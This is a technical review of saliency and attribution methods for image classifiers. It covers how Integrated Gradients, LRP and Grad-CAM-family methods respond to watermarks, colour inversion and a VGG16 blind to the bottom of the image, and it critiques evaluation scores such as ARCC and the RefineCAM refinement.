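To measure how strongly a map marks the watermark, Clark and colleagues divide the average attribution on its pixels, $W$, by the average over all $D$ pixels of the image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colour channels. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%. A relative importance (RIW) of 1 means the watermark gets 12% of the attribution, and an RIW of 2 means 24%.

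They computed the score for each test image with and without the watermark. They considered four possible causes of a high score, and also that none of them, or several together, might explain the results.

| Cause of high scores | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | Much higher for confounded networks than for the others, whether or not the image has the watermark |
| Suppression | Much higher for balanced than for no-watermark networks, and slightly below the confounded ones |
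| Novelty | High only for no-watermark networks, on images with the watermark |
| Visual salience | High for all networks when the watermark is present, and low when it is absent |

Suppression is possible because a balanced network may use the visible watermark to subtract its effect on the fur or background underneath.

The first prediction assumes that a missing watermark is as good a clue as a present one. That is true of the data, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't credit a missing watermark, because the baseline has no watermark either and so there is no change to credit. Even a perfect map of a confounded network could therefore score much higher with the watermark than without it. The fairer test is whether watermarked images score higher for confounded networks than for balanced ones.

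### High scores whatever the training

The five attribution methods were deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two forms of LRP. GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but samples random points between the baseline and noisy copies of the image. LRP-ε adds a small constant to LRP's proportional sharing rule to avoid division by zero, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The table averages the scores for cats and dogs. The last two rows are for maps made without any network.

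| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | Same images without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.0–1.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.0–1.2 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

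With the watermark, most scores are around 2, and without it they are close to 1. In Integrated Gradients maps, the watermark gets about 22% of the attribution when the network uses it as a clue and 20% when it is uninformative. Nobody could tell these two cases apart from a single map. Watermarks in random positions give similar results.

The presence of the watermark explains between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in scores across the three kinds of network. The kind of training explains only 2 to 3% of the variation between confounded and balanced networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience is the main cause.

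The figure of 2 to 3% understates the effect of training because it includes images without the watermark, which add a lot of variation unrelated to training. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors, using only watermarked images, gives about 10% for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. So the maps contain some information about whether the watermark was a clue, but far too little to diagnose a shortcut from one image.

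Whether the network saw the watermark in training has a clearer effect. Every method gave the watermark its highest score in networks trained without it, and the choice between balanced and no-watermark training explains 10 to 33% of the variation. The highest score overall, 3.0, comes from LRP-αβ with the settings Lapuschkin and others used for their ImageNet networks. Someone who took that map as evidence of a learned shortcut would be most confident about a network that never saw the watermark in training and so could not have learned to use it.

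### Brightness or edges

The Laplace filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours' values. Its maps looked much like the attribution maps, and its scores were similar. The watermark is both brighter than its surroundings and full of edges, and any map that marks it for either reason will get a high score, so these similarities don't show that the methods work like edge filters.

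To separate the two, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The inverted pictures contain the same information, and the networks performed almost exactly as before. Inversion only flips the sign of each difference, so the absolute output of the Laplace filter doesn't change, but the bright watermark now consists of low numbers.

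GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even in confounded networks, which used the watermark as a clue. Integrated Gradients did the same for confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible shift for no-watermark ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as the edge filter did.

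### Multiplying by the pixel value

The methods that reversed all multiply by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP with a baseline of zero do this by definition, and LRP-ε does it implicitly. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs $z$ and the logit's derivative with respect to that output is $d$, so that the unit's score is $zd$. LRP-ε gives input $i$ the fraction $w_i x_i / z$ of this score, which is $w_i x_i d$. This is the input's value $x_i$ times $w_i d$, the logit's derivative with respect to the input through this unit. Repeating this calculation layer by layer down to the pixels gives each pixel a score equal to its value times its gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for networks that use only ReLU units.

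One pixel is enough to show the effect. The study's watermark changes a pixel of value $x$ to $1 - m(1 - x)$, where $m$ is as low as 0.2 in the logo. A fairly dark pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.86. Suppose its gradient is 0.5 either way:

| Encoding | Gradient | Score without watermark | Score with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright is 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43 |
| Bright is 0 | −0.5 | 0.7 × −0.5 = −0.35 | 0.14 × −0.5 = −0.07 |

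The watermark nearly triples the score in the usual encoding but reduces the absolute score to a fifth in the inverted one. The network responds identically to the picture in both rows, and the absolute gradient is the same throughout.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had found the same weakness by re-encoding MNIST from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. They adjusted the first layer's constants so that the network's outputs didn't change. The maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation stayed the same, but those from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. They could also make a fixed pattern appear in the maps by adding it to every image and cancelling it inside the network.

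Integrated Gradients gave identical maps again when Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline in both encodings. The same fix would work for an exact colour inversion. In the inverted encoding, a baseline of zero is a white image, so the map shows how the picture differs from white instead of black. Each map can be correct for its baseline, but only the one with the black baseline can credit a white watermark, and users rarely have a reason to prefer one baseline.

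Ancona and colleagues defend the multiplication with an example about money. If capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, the gradient is larger for the second investment, so an extra dollar is best put there. But 100,000 dollars in the first investment becomes 105,000, while 1,000 dollars in the second becomes 10,000, so the first contributes more to the total. The example works because zero dollars means no investment. A pixel value of zero means black or white, depending on the encoding, and neither color means that the image has no content there.

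Deconvolution doesn't multiply by pixel values, so there was no reason for it to reverse. The result for LRP-αβ is harder to explain because its sharing rule uses pixel values.

### Lightness in animals and vehicles

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed whole images instead of one region. They stored 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles, and in the balanced set they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded set again relied on the clue, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

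For every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel got more attribution in bright images than in dark ones, however the model was trained. Multiplying the gradient by the input would have this effect. Average lightness was one third in dark images and two thirds in bright ones, so equal gradients would give bright images twice the score. LRP-αβ also followed brightness here, although it had not in the inverted-colour test.

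Deconvolution gave more attribution to lightness in both dark and bright images, but only for confounded networks. A method that follows what the network has learned should behave this way. On the watermarks, however, deconvolution marked the uninformative logo, as all the other methods did.

### How much comes from the network

Judging by Clark and colleagues' own numbers, what the network learned seems to play a somewhat larger role than the negligible one they describe. If gradients were equally large everywhere, a method that multiplies by the pixel value would give the watermark a score of 1.4, the same as the raw image does. Integrated Gradients gave 1.8, 1.7 and 2.4, so the averaged gradients must have been larger on the watermark, by factors of very roughly 1.3, 1.2 and 1.7. These larger gradients may also have offset the low pixel values in the inverted encoding, which could explain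 why it produced no visible shift for no-watermark networks.

Some of that extra gradient may reflect a real response to the logo. The AUROC of the no-watermark networks dropped from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87 when watermarks appeared, so the unfamiliar logo affected their output. A high score for the logo is therefore partly accurate as a description of the network, though it would mislead anyone looking for a learned shortcut.

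Bright strokes don't attract attribution if the gradient there is close to zero. The square in BlockMNIST-Top was as bright as in BlockMNIST, but it was dark in the Integrated Gradients maps. Multiplying the gradient by brightness only amplifies sensitivity the network already has, so brightness matters most in photographs, where the network is slightly sensitive almost everywhere.

The study also discards the sign of every attribution score. In a confounded network, the watermark's pixels should together raise the "dog" score, while in a balanced one their positive and negative attributions might largely cancel. Binder and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients passes the weight-randomisation test if the signs are kept. Summing the signed attributions over the watermark might therefore distinguish these networks much better than absolute values do.

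Clark and colleagues used only one type of convolutional network in each experiment and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They didn't control what lay beneath the watermark, which could be a dog's ear in one photograph and a wall in another. They also didn't test plain input gradients or adversarially trained networks, so the results don't show how far either would reduce the error. Plain gradients would avoid the multiplication but could still follow edges, as in the row of six pixels.

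The results also cast doubt on some tests in which the correct region is known. A method that favours bright or sharp-edged regions will do well if the correct region stands out, as Clark and colleagues note for artificial lesions in medical images. The lesions in their group's own brain-scan benchmark were bright spots.

### A detector of AI-made photographs

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared attribution maps with maps that ignore the network, and got a result more favourable to gradient methods. Their network estimates whether a product photograph is AI-made. They blurred regions in the order each map ranked them, and measured how much further the network's logit fell than when they blurred regions in random order. On 200 photographs that AI tools had edited locally, the advantage over random order was 0.128 for SmoothGrad and 0.119 for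 Integrated Gradients, with 95% intervals well above zero. For a map of the image's edges, it was 0.015, with an interval that included zero. On 60 fully generated images, both gradient methods again beat random order, but the edge map did not.

The ranking reversed when Kuturin and colleagues checked whether a map's highest point lay inside the edited area. It did in 65% of the photographs for the edge map, 30% for SmoothGrad and 17% for Integrated Gradients. So a map can point to the right object without showing what the network responds to, and vice versa.

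These results depend on the network and on how the test removes regions. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat a random one on that version. On the same version, replacing regions with the average colour instead of blurring them also reversed the result for a group of the researchers' own methods. But the later detector's gradient maps contained information that an edge filter lacks. This is compatible with the watermark study, because a map can rank regions better than an edge filter and still put a fifth of its attribution on an uninformative logo.

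## Grad-CAM on a network that cannot see the bottom of the image

A network may respond slightly even to an uninformative watermark, but an image region that can't affect the output should get no credit. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network whose output doesn't depend on the bottom of the image and used it to test Grad-CAM and seven related methods.

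These class activation mapping (CAM) methods build a heatmap from a network's internal feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM methods and counts CAM methods among the most widely used in explainable AI.

### How Grad-CAM builds a heatmap

A convolutional layer outputs one feature map per filter, a grid of numbers that show how strongly the filter responds at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer. Its filters respond to class-specific content such as object parts, and its maps still record where that content is. The method has five steps:

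1. Run the image through the network and keep the last feature maps $A^k$.
2. Compute the derivative of the class logit $S$ with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the derivatives over each map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid, often only 14 by 14 cells, to the size of the image.

With $Z$ cells per map, steps 3 and 4 are

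$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" marks only the cat, while guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog". Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps also located ImageNet objects with less error than boxes drawn from input gradients (56.5% against 61.1%).

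### One weight for every cell

Averaging the derivatives can misplace credit. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single 2 by 2 map, and the classifier after it uses only the top row, with a weight of 2 on each cell:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2. The bottom-right cell has the strongest response, 3, but its derivative is zero, and changing the response to 0 would leave the logit at 2. Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives to get a weight of 1 and multiplies the whole map by it. The bottom-right cell therefore scores 3, while the top-left cell, which produced the entire logit, scores 1.

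Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, described this problem and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own derivative:

$$L_{\text{HiRes}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

In the example, it gives the top-left cell a score of 2 and the other cells zero.

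The two methods differ only if the derivative varies within a map. Many networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, replace each final map with its average before the last layer, so all the cells in a map have the same derivative. Averaging the derivatives then changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods give identical heatmaps at the layer that produces these maps. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports that the methods are strikingly similar on malware converted to images. Its network, MobileNetV2, normally averages its final maps too, which would explain the result. The error arises in networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers weight each position separately, and applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer can also cause it.

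### The error in a network with random weights

A real layer has hundreds of maps, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, so the misplaced credit could cancel out. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that on average it doesn't, at least in a small untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small square, and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps are zero. All other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. For a cell whose filters cover the image patch $m$, the expected Grad-CAM score satisfies

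$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where the maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the lower half.

The proof relies on the ReLU in step 4. Each map's weight is an average of random numbers, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. For fixed filters, the same holds for the weighted sum at any cell where a filter responds. The ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average after the ReLU is positive.

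The number 20 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which the proof uses to simplify its result. The exact expression before that step is positive even with a single filter, and it is proportional to $\lVert m\rVert_2$ with the same factor for every cell, whether or not the cell is connected to the output. Averaged over many random initialisations, Grad-CAM therefore shows only how bright each part of the image is.

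The theorem doesn't cover trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that, under some conditions, networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but that doesn't establish the effect for a realistic classifier. The theorem also allows only one linear layer after the convolution. They defend this restriction by saying that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but ResNet averages its feature maps before that layer, which prevents this error.

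### Cutting off the bottom of the image

To test a trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. They removed the last pooling step, which left 256 final maps of 14 by 14 cells. Then they permanently set to zero every weight connecting the lower 9 rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer.

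After this cut, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. That is less than nine fourteenths of the image because the five connected rows also depend on pixels further down. Tracing backward through the network, we add one row for each convolution and double the number of rows at each pooling step. The five rows therefore depend on 8 rows at the input to the last block, then 19, 41 and 84 at the inputs to earlier blocks, and finally 170 rows of the image.

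After training on ImageNet, the network had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Its first guess was right for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. ImageNet objects are usually near the centre of the image, so the network can usually classify them from the visible part.

The researchers then made two test sets of 100 images each, with one image per animal class. Every image shows one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The joins look artificial, so for STACK-GEN they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the pictures to put the lower animal mostly in the strip.

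The error is the L2 norm of the heatmap in the strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole heatmap, times 100. A uniform heatmap would put 24% of its attribution in the strip but score 49, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

| Method | How it weights the maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average derivative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive derivatives, adjusted with higher-order ones | 28.8 | 28.5 |
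| XGrad-CAM | Average derivative, with more weight on cells that respond strongly | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Logit for the image masked by the map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the logit when the map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximise the logit of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
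| HiResCAM | Each cell's own derivative | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method except HiResCAM uses one weight for a whole map and gives credit to the strip. Ablation-CAM does this even though it measures a map's effect by removing the map instead of using gradients, so imprecise gradients aren't the cause. In the 2 by 2 example, removing the map lowers the logit from 2 to 0, so the map as a whole does matter. Ablation-CAM then credits every cell in proportion to its response, which is the same mistake Grad-CAM makes.

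Eshghi and colleagues write that methods that don't use gradients may be more faithful, though they take more computation. On this test, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, and the scores of all three varied widely between images. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the layers after the feature maps, so its heatmaps can't reflect the cut, and it did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap would.

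The test images are deliberately hard, because filters that respond to the upper animal also respond to the lower one. Ordinary photographs would probably give lower scores. The images also show a flaw in judging heatmaps by how well they locate objects, as Selvaraju and colleagues did. The strip does contain an animal of the correct class, so misplaced credit could count as a success in a localisation test.

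### An error that lies wholly in the method

No path leads from the strip to the logit, so any credit in the strip is the attribution method's error, whatever the network has learned. In BlockMNIST, by contrast, one can defend feature leakage as an accurate description of the network.

Plain input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are all exactly zero in the strip, because the gradient there is zero for every possible image and multiplying it by a pixel's value still gives zero. Grad-CAM fails this test by highlighting the strip, even though it passed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which doesn't check which regions a heatmap highlights.

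In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele ran a similar test on more kinds of method. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification layers, so that the other three couldn't affect its logits. The top-left and bottom-right photographs were of the same class, and Grad-CAM's heatmap for the top-left logit highlighted both. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation assigned no attribution to the disconnected photographs. Layer-CAM, which multiplies each cell by its own derivative if that derivative is positive, also avoided the error.

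Giving no credit to a disconnected region is only a minimum requirement. When Rao and colleagues let the network classify the grid as a whole, input gradients were almost as likely to give positive scores outside the correct photograph as inside it, while Grad-CAM located it well. But Grad-CAM has an easier task because it explains only the layers after the last feature maps. Integrated Gradients did about as well when applied to those same maps.

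### Where HiResCAM is reliable

HiResCAM gives the strip no credit because a disconnected cell always has a derivative of zero. If the final maps feed directly into a single linear layer, HiResCAM's sum over maps at each cell, before the ReLU, is also exactly the amount that the cell adds to the logit. This stronger guarantee doesn't apply to the modified VGG16, which has three fully connected layers.

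HiResCAM also makes the opposite error on this network. Its heatmap is blank over the lower 136 rows of the image, or 61%, but only 54 rows are cut off from the logit. The other 82 can still affect it through the connected cells above them. Enlarging the grid assumes that each cell represents the pixels directly beneath it, but the cell responds to a much larger area. Grad-CAM relies on the same assumption, even in networks where it agrees with HiResCAM. Input gradients avoid this assumption because they trace the logit back to individual pixels.

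Looking at the heatmaps is a poor way to find these errors. Draelos and Carin tested photographs of 20 kinds of object on networks that end in one fully connected layer, where HiResCAM shows the exact contributions. They asked online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 pairs of image and class. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also matched the objects' outlines slightly better overall. Grad-CAM tends to spread credit over a larger, smoother area, which often covers more of the object than the network used.

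In medicine, the same tendency can make a sound network look unreliable. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall, suggesting that the network used those regions to detect lung abnormalities. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlights the lungs.

### Geometric shapes over busy backgrounds

The unseen strip tests one kind of error, but it doesn't show whether a heatmap is correct in the visible part of the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses images for which the whole correct map is at least approximately known. Each shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and these six kinds of shape are the classes. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and all six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background doesn't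 help predict the label. Some shapes are very small, which makes them hard to mark with a coarse heatmap.

Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on images with backgrounds that were not in the training set. The paper concludes that the networks classify by shape, and treats the shape's pixels as the correct attribution. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks ignore the background, as a severed connection would. As with the square in BlockMNIST, a high score on the background could come from the network's sensitivity to it or from the attribution method.

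The study compares heatmaps from five CAM methods and five other attribution methods with the correct answers, mainly to find out which evaluation scores are reliable on ordinary photographs. Average Drop, a common score, agreed least with the correct answers. It measures how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted area stays visible, so a heatmap that highlights everything gets a perfect score.

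The score that agreed best was the paper's own, ARCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

- **ROAD:** a version of the removal test that compares replacing the highest-ranked pixels with replacing the lowest-ranked ones.
- **Coherency:** how similar the heatmap stays when the method is applied again to the highlighted area alone.
- **Compactness:** how little of the image the heatmap highlights.

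A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.13, while their ordinary average is 0.48. On a second artificial dataset, of birds assembled from parts, ARCC and ROAD alone did about equally well.

The paper also proposes a refinement, RefineCAM, which combines the detail of early layers with the class-specific information of later ones. It computes a heatmap at each of several layers, enlarges the heatmaps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel that scores 0.9 at one layer, 0.8 at the next and 0.1 at the last ends up at 0.07 before the final rescaling, so only pixels that score high at every layer stay bright.

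On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the average ARCC score in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network and lowered it in the other seven. For Grad-CAM++, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. For Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, the score fell on all four networks. These results don't support the paper's claim that RefineCAM consistently outperforms existing methods.

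The comparison also favours RefineCAM in two ways. The unrefined heatmaps come from an early layer, where CAM methods are noisy, rather than the last layer, which people normally use. Multiplying heatmaps also tends to shrink the highlighted area, which raises the ARCC score through its compactness term.

RefineCAM multiplies the layers' heatmaps, so it can remove credit but can't restore it. If every layer's heatmap marks the same part of the unseen strip, the product will mark it too. Starting from HiResCAM would keep the strip dark on the modified VGG16, but the 82 visible rows above it would also stay dark, because the last layer's heatmap is zero in those rows.
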